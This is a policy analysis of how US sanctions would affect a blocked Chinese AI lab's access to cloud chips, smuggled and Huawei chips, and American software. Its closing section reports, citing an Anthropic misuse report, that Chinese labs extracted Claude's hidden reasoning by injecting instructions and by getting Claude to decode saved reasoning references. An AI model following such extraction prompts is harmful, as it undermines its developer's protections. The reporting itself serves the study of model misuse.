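An American cloud company could not rent any chips to a blocked lab. The ban would also cover ordinary servers, storage and databases, which the export rule does not restrict. If the lab had paid in advance, the company would have to freeze the balance and could not refund it. The lab might also lose access to its stored files unless a licence allowed it to retrieve them. A wind-down licence like the one for MiraclePlus would give the lab three months to move off the company's servers.

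Blocking would probably matter most for data centres inside the United States. The export rule is aimed at overseas data centres, and a chip in Virginia that never leaves the country is not an export. A Chinese lab may therefore still be able to rent it, if an American company is willing to accept the political risk. A designation would end that possibility. (Moonshot's reported revenue-sharing talks with US clouds concern income from its models rather than a supply of chips.)

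If the US blocked a lab by name, the lab would also remain blocked after moving its headquarters. The export rule depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese founder might escape it by setting up a genuinely independent company in Singapore. Because blocking does not depend on location, it could also cut off a French or Emirati developer to which the limit on remote access does not apply.

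#### Foreign data centres

A data centre in Malaysia or Germany could in principle rent a blocked lab 300 Blackwell chips without an export licence, if it accepted payment in a currency other than the dollar. It might accept yuan for a contract that small, but a data centre owed $150 million on a larger contract would have to find a use for that much yuan.

Above the limit, the provider would need an export licence from Commerce, and might need a second licence from OFAC if a US bank or American staff were involved. Commerce would be very unlikely to approve a large rental to a company that the Treasury had just blocked. A designation would therefore make refusal nearly certain under the November rule's case-by-case review, even though the two licences are legally separate.

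Data-centre landlords might withdraw before either problem arose. DayOne, a large data-centre operator, cut ties with Speedmatrix after the US put Speedmatrix on a trade blacklist, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Speedmatrix is the Malaysian unit of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. If the blacklist was the Entity List, as seems likely, the listing alone did not forbid DayOne to rent out space and electricity. But US export rules do forbid anyone to store or service goods they know were exported illegally, so DayOne may have had a legal as well as a commercial reason for caution.

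Suppliers and lenders also put pressure on companies that rent out computing power. In the week after the export rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Bloomberg reported that international banks had frozen billions of dollars in loans for Asian data centres with ties to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Both reports appear in *Southeast Asia's AI data center bets turning into stranded assets* (Wong, 2026). The rule allows suppliers to apply for licences and gives existing services until February, so Nvidia and the banks seem to have gone further than it required, at least for a time.

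These reactions followed export controls that do not threaten a bank's accounts in New York. If a blocked lab's entry on the sanctions list carried a warning about secondary sanctions, lenders would have more reason to insist that a data centre drop the lab. The data centre could lose a $500 million loan over a tenant that pays it $10 million a year. Without such a warning, a foreign data centre with spare chips and little need for American finance might keep a small tenant and wait to see what others did, though its government might also influence the decision.

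#### Chinese clouds

A blocked lab could most safely rent from a Chinese cloud company, since it can take payment in yuan. Alibaba supplies MiniMax and invested about $800 million in Moonshot in 2024, reportedly in part as cloud credits. The main risk is that Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, would over-comply by refusing service that the sanctions allow. A Chinese state telecoms company with a cloud business would have less to lose, since the US has already forced the large state telecoms companies off the New York Stock Exchange.

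US export conditions may still limit who can use some of the chips in Chinese clouds. In January 2026 the US set terms for selling certain advanced chips to China, and President Trump has cleared exports of Nvidia's H200. The buyer must screen its customers and prevent remote access by unauthorised parties, including those prohibited by part 744 of the export regulations (Federal Register, 2026). Part 744 contains the Entity List and restricts exports to parties blocked under some sanctions programmes. A Chinese cloud provider that bought H200s on these terms might therefore have to deny a blocked lab access to them, depending on which sanctions programme the Treasury used to block the lab.

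This condition would be hard to check inside China. According to documents described in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), Moonshot has already signed a contract to rent 32 servers with banned Nvidia B300 chips in the Chinese city of Qingyang. Moonshot disputes the documents. Even a Chinese cloud provider that complied could still offer older Nvidia chips and Chinese-made ones. The lab would struggle to get enough of them, because it would be competing for domestic capacity with every other Chinese lab that loses its overseas contracts.

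### Can the United States enforce this?

One legal objection is that Congress and the bureau built export controls around the movement of goods. Stanciuc noted that before the November rule, it was unclear whether the bureau could regulate cloud contracts at all. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to give it that power. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable".

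The rule regulates chips, which are goods, and reaches rentals only indirectly. This works well for chips that Nvidia has yet to ship. It is weaker for a data centre that bought its chips years ago and has not moved them since, because the government has to argue that a change of customer needs a licence even when no hardware changes hands. But a data centre operator that wants more American chips has little reason to challenge that argument in court. Blocking sanctions avoid this problem because the Treasury's powers already cover services.

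Another objection is that it is hard to tell who is using a chip. A lab in Beijing can rent through a Thai reseller, which can rent through a company in Singapore, and the data centre's operator sees only encrypted traffic and a paying customer. The White House has accused Moonshot of reaching restricted chips through an unnamed party in Thailand. The export rule applies only if the supplier or operator has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. In US export law, this includes being aware that the use is highly probable, but an operator that was deceived may have a defence.

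Larger rentals are harder to hide. Few customers rent 8,000 Blackwell chips, and a new company that asked for them would attract questions about who owns and funds it. The rule requires data centres to examine direct and indirect ownership, and Commerce has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. A lab could more easily hide several contracts for 200 chips each, which would help it serve users and run small experiments but would be a poor way to train a leading model.

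Blocking gives American cloud providers a stronger reason to check who their customers are, because they can face civil penalties for serving a blocked party even if they did not know who it was. Foreign providers would not have the same duty. Blocking a lab would therefore do most to stop it from secretly renting from American companies, which are already the most cautious.

### Lost American sales

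Nvidia and other chipmakers lose business if foreign data centres cannot get chips or find tenants. *Nvidia-backed Firmus will build a 360MW AI data centre in Indonesia* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Firmus, an Australian company, planned a campus on the island of Batam with access to 170,000 Nvidia chips through 2028. At an assumed $35,000 each, the chips would cost about $6 billion. Because Firmus is not American, the November rule now requires a licence for them, even if no Chinese customer uses them. Critics of such controls add that buyers who cannot rely on American deliveries will eventually turn to Huawei.

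Defenders of the rule can answer that a licence requirement is not a ban, and that American companies can still build in the same countries without a licence. Nvidia has also had more orders than it could fill for much of the past three years, so a chip that does not go to Batam may go to Texas instead. This answer is convincing while chips are scarce, but it would be less so if supply caught up with demand, or if the reported halt in shipments lasted for months and customers with no Chinese tenants went elsewhere.

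Blocking one lab would cost American companies much less. They would lose that lab's business and perhaps some business from data centres that kept renting to it, but an Indonesian data centre with other customers could keep buying chips on the same terms. Moonshot's whole Indonesian deal was worth less than 0.1% of Nvidia's revenue in its last financial year.

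## Could smuggled or Chinese-made chips replace what a lab loses?

Smuggled and Chinese-made chips could probably keep a blocked lab's products online, but they would not give it enough computing power to keep up with the leading American labs. Chinese labs already face most of this shortage, because US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China whether or not the Treasury has blocked the buyer. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI.

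### What blocking adds to the export controls

Export controls restrict goods by type and destination, and they don't cover some useful equipment, such as storage, ordinary servers and slower chips. A blocked lab still could not buy this equipment from Nvidia, AMD, the server maker Super Micro or any other American company without a licence. A Taiwanese server maker is not a US person and could probably sell the lab ordinary machines for yuan. But the large Taiwanese firms earn much of their money from American cloud companies, so they would have little reason to take the risk.

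Blocking could also scare off the lenders and brokers behind a purchase. Many sanctions programmes let the Treasury block anyone who gives a blocked party material support, though the 2022 trade-secrets law covers only support for the theft itself. The risk of being blocked matters more to a Singapore trading company with a dollar account than to a Shenzhen dealer who sells for yuan and breaks no Chinese law by reselling banned chips. It also adds little deterrent for a smuggler who already risks an American prison sentence.

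No designation can switch off chips already running in China, and Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips have no remote kill switch. Some labs own many of these chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites an early 2025 estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had at least 10,000 Nvidia H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 of the much weaker H20s. Those H100s and H800s alone could repeat the main training run of DeepSeek's V3 model in about six days.

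But chips do fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and problems with the chips or their memory caused more than half of them. Restarting fixes some of these faults, but others require a replacement chip, which a blocked lab would have to get without Nvidia's help.

### Nvidia's legal sales to China

In January 2026 the United States began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The H200 is from the Hopper generation, the one before Blackwell, and computes as fast as the H100 but has more memory. The US government has approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The government also charges a 25% tariff on the chips when they pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, where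 TSMC makes them.

Beijing has limited this trade more than Washington has, because it wants Chinese companies to rely less on American technology. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries in July as negligible. In August Beijing let some chips in under case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Washington allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval, according to two unnamed people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026).

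Nvidia has since stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in mid-November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to October 25 but had no plans to sell more, and she did not say why.

These figures are hard to reconcile. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may have sold many of the Hong Kong chips in another quarter or not yet counted them as sales, or the 600,000 figure may be too high. If it is right, Beijing could increase China's supply by the equivalent of about two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output just by approving the imports. A blocked lab might still be unable to use any of these chips, because the American terms of sale may require the Chinese cloud companies that own them to turn the lab away.

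### How many chips have smugglers brought in?

Estimates of smuggling often use H100 equivalents, which compare a chip's 8-bit arithmetic speed with that of one Nvidia H100. A Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The unit doesn't account for differences in memory, networking or software.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | Dealers in China multiplied by sales per dealer |
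| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | CNAS's figure for 2024, projected through 2025 |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Dealers' sales combined with known cases |

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggling supplied about 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. Epoch AI's later median estimate of smuggled computing power equals about a third of all the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025.

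Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates diversion at 660,000 H100 equivalents by combining two separate calculations. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. It discounts the doubtful allegations, then scales up the total on the assumption that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gives about 700,000.

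The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI allows for a detection rate between 10% and 80%. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total. Singapore's Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. It is unclear whether the other roughly 50,000 went to China.

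The three estimates also aren't fully independent, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence that they're right. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure, and Epoch AI used part of CNAS's model to calculate dealers' sales. According to Stan, SemiAnalysis has estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips got through, which is consistent with all three estimates but too vague to favour any of them.

Customs data provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If smuggled servers made up the whole difference, and cost about as much per unit of computing power as those in the Super Micro case, they would equal roughly 180,000 H100s. Some of the difference could have an innocent explanation, such as goods that only passed through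 Malaysia.

#### The largest prosecutions

In March 2026 US agents arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors also charged the company's general manager in Taiwan, who was still a fugitive when Fortune (2026) reported the arrests. They allege that the three sent $2.5 billion of servers to another company, which passed most of them on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

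Other cases are smaller. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that US authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million of servers. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that in August Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over the alleged smuggling of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300, a newer Blackwell chip. At eight chips per server, that is about 1,040 chips.

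Epoch AI thinks the disruption of several large smuggling operations may have reduced the flow of chips to China. But C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still getting there.

A lab would find it hard to plan around smuggled chips. One dealer told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. A lab that needed 8,000 matching chips for a training cluster might have to combine many orders, and an arrest could leave the cluster unfinished. The lab would also get no warranty or technical support from Nvidia.

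### The Qingyang rental

According to documents seen by Bloomberg, Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips in the Chinese city of Qingyang for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or about $2 million per server. Bloomberg estimated that this was about four and a half times the going rate in the United States, which gives some idea of how much scarcity raises the price.

The Qingyang contract covers only 256 chips, at eight per server. Renting the 8,000 chips that Moonshot sought in Europe would cost about $2 billion on the same terms, compared with $450 million at the American rate. The higher figure is nearly seven times what MiniMax spent on research and development in the first half of 2026.

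Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner and did not take part in or approve the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained a US export licence for the chips. Nvidia and Super Micro said they do no business with the companies involved.

The price may also differ from what an ordinary customer would pay. The servers' owner, a Beijing company called Lingmeixin whose website describes it as a distributor of DJI drones, used the contract and the servers as security for a loan of 200 million yuan, and a borrower benefits from showing its bank a valuable contract. Still, other prices in China were high too. A university procurement notice in October listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $66,000) each, roughly twice the $30,000 assumed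 above. Later that month, a seller quoted about three times the previous year's price for an eight-chip server, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026).

Blocking Moonshot might do little to stop a deal like this one. Lingmeixin bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcohol and borrowed the money from Beijing Zhongguancun Bank. If the payments were all in yuan, no US bank needed to handle them, and a small lender with few American customers would have little reason to fear secondary sanctions.

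### How Chinese chips are made and where supply falls short

Chinese-made chips would be a more dependable substitute than smuggled ones, since a lab can buy them openly and pay in yuan. Huawei also has less to lose than most suppliers by serving a blocked customer. It has been on the Entity List since 2019, and in November 2026 a Brooklyn jury convicted it of bank fraud, sanctions violations and conspiracy to steal trade secrets (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*), though it says it will appeal. But Huawei still has customers and banks abroad, so it would have some reason to fear being blocked itself.

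The main difficulty is producing enough good chips. Someone has to design the chip, print its circuits on silicon and attach fast memory. Thousands of finished chips then have to work together, which takes networking equipment and software.

#### Design

Huawei's main AI chip for 2026 is the Ascend 950. It can perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half as many as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. In 4-bit arithmetic, which many companies use to run finished models cheaply, Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950.

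The difference in value for money is smaller. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the better version of the Ascend 950 and $40,000 for the B300, so Nvidia's chip offers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. The two offer roughly equal memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can read and write its memory) per dollar, which is often more important when a model is generating text. But a blocked lab would not be able to buy a B300 at the normal price. If it had to pay a markup like the one in Qingyang, the Ascend would be cheaper for the same amount of arithmetic, going by the chips' specifications.

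Nvidia's per-chip lead over Huawei will probably grow. Epoch AI expects the gap to be about 17.5-fold in 2027 and does not expect Huawei to catch up by 2030.

#### Fabrication

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes most of Huawei's new processors. Export controls prevent it from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Only one company makes these machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

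Until recently, Huawei could avoid this problem by using silicon from TSMC. Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip) that TSMC made despite export controls, according to SemiAnalysis figures in The Decoder. It used them for much of its production in 2024 and 2025.

SMIC can probably make enough dies to take over. SemiAnalysis expected it to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and estimated that as few as 20,000 could supply several million chips a year, according to 3DTested. (A wafer is a disc of silicon that holds many dies.) But SMIC's less advanced process makes large dies more likely to have defects, which is probably why Huawei chose smaller ones for the Ascend 950.

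#### Memory

Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's production. AI chips usually need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all of it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the danger in such a concentrated market is losing the part altogether, since even a large price rise would add little to the cost of the final product.

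The United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks by then, but Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only starting to produce HBM in large amounts. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with memory from several sources:

- 750,000 use a slower type of memory that Chinese companies can supply.
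- 430,000 are older Ascend 910C chips with foreign HBM, which Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in.
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 use HBM smuggled in 2026.

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory. The estimate for smuggled memory is especially uncertain because Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Even so, Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, it could produce only about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Smuggling ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied would raise that share to about 11%, but Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

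This makes CXMT's legal position important to every Chinese lab. If Washington went ahead with the company's delayed addition to the Entity List, and this made it harder for CXMT to buy and maintain factory equipment, the listing could reduce the supply of Chinese AI chips far more than blocking one lab would.

#### Networking and software

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's current racks join 72 chips, which can all exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei's CloudMatrix joins 384, and the company plans to ship a system with up to 8,192 in late 2026. In a system that large, distant chips have slower and more crowded connections than neighbouring ones, so software has to keep most traffic between neighbouring chips. More chips also mean higher power use and more breakdowns. Epoch AI nevertheless considers large systems the area where Huawei competes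 best with Nvidia.

Huawei's programming tools, CANN, are much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Labs therefore tend to get a smaller share of the theoretical speed from an Ascend chip than from an Nvidia chip, and comparisons in H100 equivalents probably make Huawei's chips look better than they are. The tools could improve if Chinese labs use Ascend chips more, because the labs would find problems for Huawei to fix. For now, Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

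### Which models have Chinese chips trained?

Training a leading model is the hardest task for Chinese chips because thousands of them have to work together for weeks. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

Other leading labs have named Nvidia hardware in their technical reports. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Moonshot used H800s for Kimi K2, and MiniMax used 512 for the reinforcement-learning stage of M1's training, in which the model improves by trial and error. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023. The White House says Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3.

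Huawei has trained large models on its own chips, so large training runs on Chinese chips are possible. In 2025 its researchers reported using 8,192 Ascend chips to train Pangu Ultra, which has 135 billion parameters, and about 6,000 to train Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion. Zhipu, a Beijing lab on the Entity List, said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend hardware. But an ordinary lab doesn't know the chips as well as Huawei's engineers do, and training an image generator is a weaker test than training a leading general-purpose model.

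Chinese chips are more useful for inference than for training. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, for example, could run on chips from Huawei and its Chinese rival Cambricon on the day of its release in September 2025. Huawei has designed one version of its Ascend 950 chip for reading a user's prompt, which needs relatively little memory bandwidth. The other has faster memory and is better suited to writing the answer. A blocked lab could use both to serve its users and save its Nvidia chips for training.

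### Chinese output compared with one American lab

The table gives the main quantities in H100 equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's production of AI computing power. That implies about 220,000 H100 equivalents for its rivals, which include Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba.

| Computing power | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million |
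| China's total, including chips rented abroad | 2.8 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 |
| Held by xAI at the end of 2025 | About 660,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | 600,000 |
| Other Chinese chipmakers' output in 2026 | About 220,000 |

China's chipmakers together will produce about 1.1 million H100 equivalents in 2026, which all Chinese AI companies will have to share. That is less than twice what xAI, one American lab, had at the end of 2025, when it held about 3% of the world's AI computing power. If xAI has kept that share while Nvidia shipped another 23 million H100 equivalents, it now has more than China's chipmakers will produce this year.

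China's total of 2.8 million comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which gives a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Much of this computing power is abroad, where the November export rule now limits access.

One favoured lab could still get a useful number of Chinese chips. The 8,000 Blackwell chips that Moonshot wanted in Europe are equivalent to about 18,000 H100s. Replacing them would take about 36,000 Ascend 950s and cost roughly $730 million at Epoch AI's assumed price. Those 36,000 chips are only 2.4% of the chips Huawei will make in 2026, but 11% of the Ascend 950s with the faster memory. Beijing could probably find them for a lab it considered important, but another Chinese company would then go without. The lab would also need time to adapt its software, and its cluster would probably run more slowly than this comparison implies.

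A blocked developer in France or the United Arab Emirates would have fewer options. Neither country makes advanced AI chips in quantity, and Huawei has few to spare for customers abroad. The US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break US export rules. A European cloud company that depends on Nvidia would probably heed this warning, though a Chinese lab might ignore it.

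## Which software services and US models would a lab lose?

A blocked lab would lose every software service it gets from an American company, though a Chinese lab could replace most of them within weeks. App stores outside China and the outputs of leading US models would be harder to replace. Several Chinese labs have reportedly used those outputs to train their own models. The companies selling the US models already forbid this, so a designation would add fairly little.

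GitHub, Hugging Face, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are US persons, so they would have to stop serving a blocked lab unless OFAC licensed them to continue. The table lists what American companies provide, roughly from easiest to hardest for a Chinese lab to replace.

| Service | What would stop | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Office and security software | Subscriptions, updates and support | Chinese products such as Feishu and WPS Office |
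| Code hosting | Accounts on GitHub | The lab's own server, or Gitee in China |
| Nvidia's licensed software and support | Paid licences, bug fixes and help from engineers | Versions already installed, and the lab's own engineers |
| Model hosting | The lab's account on Hugging Face | Alibaba's ModelScope |
| App stores | New downloads and updates | Websites, and Chinese stores for Android phones |
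| US models | Answers to train on, and help with research | Chinese models, or US models reached through middlemen |

### Code hosting

More than 100 million programmers use GitHub, which Microsoft owns, to store and share code. GitHub bars blocked parties, including those not on the SDN List, from all its features. It also forbids others to use the site on their behalf, so an engineer at a blocked lab would not be allowed to move the lab's work to a personal account.

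Companies keep unpublished code in private repositories. GitHub says it understands the law to forbid it from letting users download or delete the contents of these repositories under some categories of trade restriction. A lab would rarely lose its code this way, because programmers use Git, a tool that normally gives each of them a full copy of a project and its history. The lab could more easily lose its records of discussions and the automatic tests that run on GitHub's machines, unless it had copied them beforehand.

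GitHub has shown that it will lobby for sanctioned users. In July 2019 it blocked users in Iran, Syria and Crimea from most of its services, and its chief executive, Nat Friedman, said it was doing only what the law required, according to Silicon Republic's *GitHub has blocked developers from Iran, Syria and Crimea* (2019). GitHub later obtained an OFAC licence to restore all its services in Iran, including paid ones. That licence helped ordinary programmers caught by sanctions on a whole country but did not cover blocked parties. A lab that the US had blocked by name would have a much weaker case for a licence.

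GitLab, an American rival to GitHub, sells software that companies can run on their own servers. Under GitLab's *Trade Compliance* policy, users need US government authorisation to transfer it to anyone on the SDN List or the Entity List. A blocked lab could use a free open-source program instead.

Sanctions can also push people out of open-source projects. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux operating system, removed about a dozen developers with Russian ties from its list of maintainers, the people who review changes to parts of the code. He cited only "compliance requirements". Another senior developer, James Bottomley, later explained that people could not be listed as maintainers if their employer was on the SDN List or was owned or controlled by a company on it.

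The Linux Foundation, which supports the project, is American and has to obey US sanctions. Its *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* warns that sanctions restrict almost all interactions with a blocked party, including in open-source communities. Still, Bottomley's test was broader than OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, which counts ownership but not control, so the project may have removed some people it could legally have kept.

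The Russian developers could still download and use Linux. Engineers at a blocked lab might similarly lose their roles in PyTorch or vLLM, two widely used AI programs under the same foundation. The lab would have less influence over software it depends on and would have to maintain more of its own changes.

### Office and security software

The best-documented withdrawals of service involve the International Criminal Court (ICC). In February 2025 the US sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, who then lost access to a Microsoft email account. An Associated Press report carried by WOKV said Microsoft had cancelled it. Microsoft (2025) said it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection and had never suspended its services to the court itself. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported that Microsoft suspended the account in consultation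 with the court and had since changed its policies.

Microsoft later told a committee of the British Parliament that the court had decided how to respond to the sanction. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, the company then apologised for an inaccuracy in its evidence and asked for a correction, but it maintains that the court decides which users have access.

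It therefore remains unclear who decided to cut Khan off. But Khan lost access while the court kept its service because the US had sanctioned Khan but not yet the court. A lab might likewise keep its service if the US blocked only its founder, provided that the founder owned less than half of the company. If the US blocked the lab itself, Microsoft would have to cut off everyone there.

American companies also stopped serving the court's judges. Judge Beti Hohler recalls in *Life under sanctions* that Apple, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal closed accounts overnight without warning. These companies are US persons and were legally required to act. Most European companies were not, but some also stopped providing services. Verfassungsblog (2025) describes a European bank closing a sanctioned person's account as an example of over-compliance.

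The Dutch company ProcoliX, which provided the court with cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts in September 2026, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026). The US had not yet sanctioned the court as a whole. A lab that replaces an American supplier with a European one could lose the new supplier in the same way.

The US blocked the entire International Criminal Court on October 9, 2026. The same day, it issued a general licence for telecommunications and enterprise software, one of four listed in OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026). The Russian state agency Sputnik, relaying a Dutch newspaper's report, says American companies may keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software with no end date (*媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作*, 2026). A State Department spokesperson told the newspaper that sanctions often include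 exemptions that serve American economic and security interests.

Blocking an organisation does not always end its software contracts, but the US government would have less reason to make an exception for a lab that competes with American companies. MiraclePlus received three months to wind down its business and no lasting permission for software.

The International Criminal Court decided in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source alternative, according to Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*. The licence a year later suggests the court still used some American software. A Chinese lab would find such a switch easier, since many Chinese technology companies already use Feishu, ByteDance's product for messages, documents and meetings. A French developer that relied on Microsoft would face a switch more like the court's.

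Replacing security services would take more care. Browsers use certificates to check that a website is genuine, and several of the main issuers are American. A lab would need new certificates from a non-US issuer that browsers trust, preferably before the old ones expired.

### Nvidia's software and support

CUDA is free to download, but Nvidia's licence requires users to confirm that US law does not prohibit them from receiving the software. A blocked lab could not truthfully confirm this. Copies it had already installed would keep working, because CUDA does not need permission from Nvidia's servers each time it runs.

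A lab would lose official access to new versions of Nvidia's software, which fix security flaws and often make the same chips faster. It could probably get them through someone else, in breach of the licence, but it could not ask Nvidia's engineers why a large training run kept failing. DeepSeek probably needs less of this help than most labs, because its engineers wrote some of the code for V3 at a lower level than CUDA usually requires.

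### Hosting models and apps

Hugging Face, the main site where developers find and download open-weight models, is based in New York, so it would have to close a blocked lab's account. Chinese developers would be little affected, because they have needed a workaround to access the site since 2023 and can use ModelScope instead. The lab would lose its easiest way of reaching developers in Europe or India, although anyone who had already downloaded its models would keep them.

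Apple and Google would have to remove a blocked lab's apps. Apple's developer agreement already excludes parties on the SDN List. Apple would also have to remove the apps from its store in mainland China, since the same American company controls it. Google's store does not operate there, and people with Android phones use stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi and others.

Outside China, the lab could offer its Android app on its own website. This may become harder, because Google announced in 2025 that it would start requiring developers to verify their identity even for apps installed from outside its store, though experienced users would have some way to bypass the requirement. Most iPhone users would have to use the lab's website in a browser. That works well enough for a chatbot, but the lab would lose many casual users who find new apps by searching an app store, along with the payments the store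 collects.

### Learning from US models

A lab that is behind can use a better model to train its own. In the simplest form of distillation, it sends the better model a large set of questions, discards the bad answers, and trains its own model to produce answers like the good ones. The alternative, reinforcement learning, takes a great deal of compute because most attempts at a hard problem fail. Copying worked solutions lets the lab avoid much of this trial and error.

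DeepSeek measured the difference in its 2025 paper on the R1 model. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them from the much larger R1, and the Qwen model then solved 72.6% of the problems from a hard American mathematics contest. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone solved 47%. A lab building a leading model would probably gain less from training on another model's outputs, since its own model would start closer to that model in ability. The lab would also still need the compute for the earlier and usually larger stage of training on general text.

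A model's reasoning, the steps it writes before its answer, is especially useful to copy, so American labs hide or summarise it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning in the answer. DeepSeek and Moonshot saved the coded reference that Claude returned in place of its reasoning and got Claude to turn it back into text in a new session.

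The September 2026 report attributes about 190 million exchanges with Claude to five Chinese companies. An exchange is one request and its response.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
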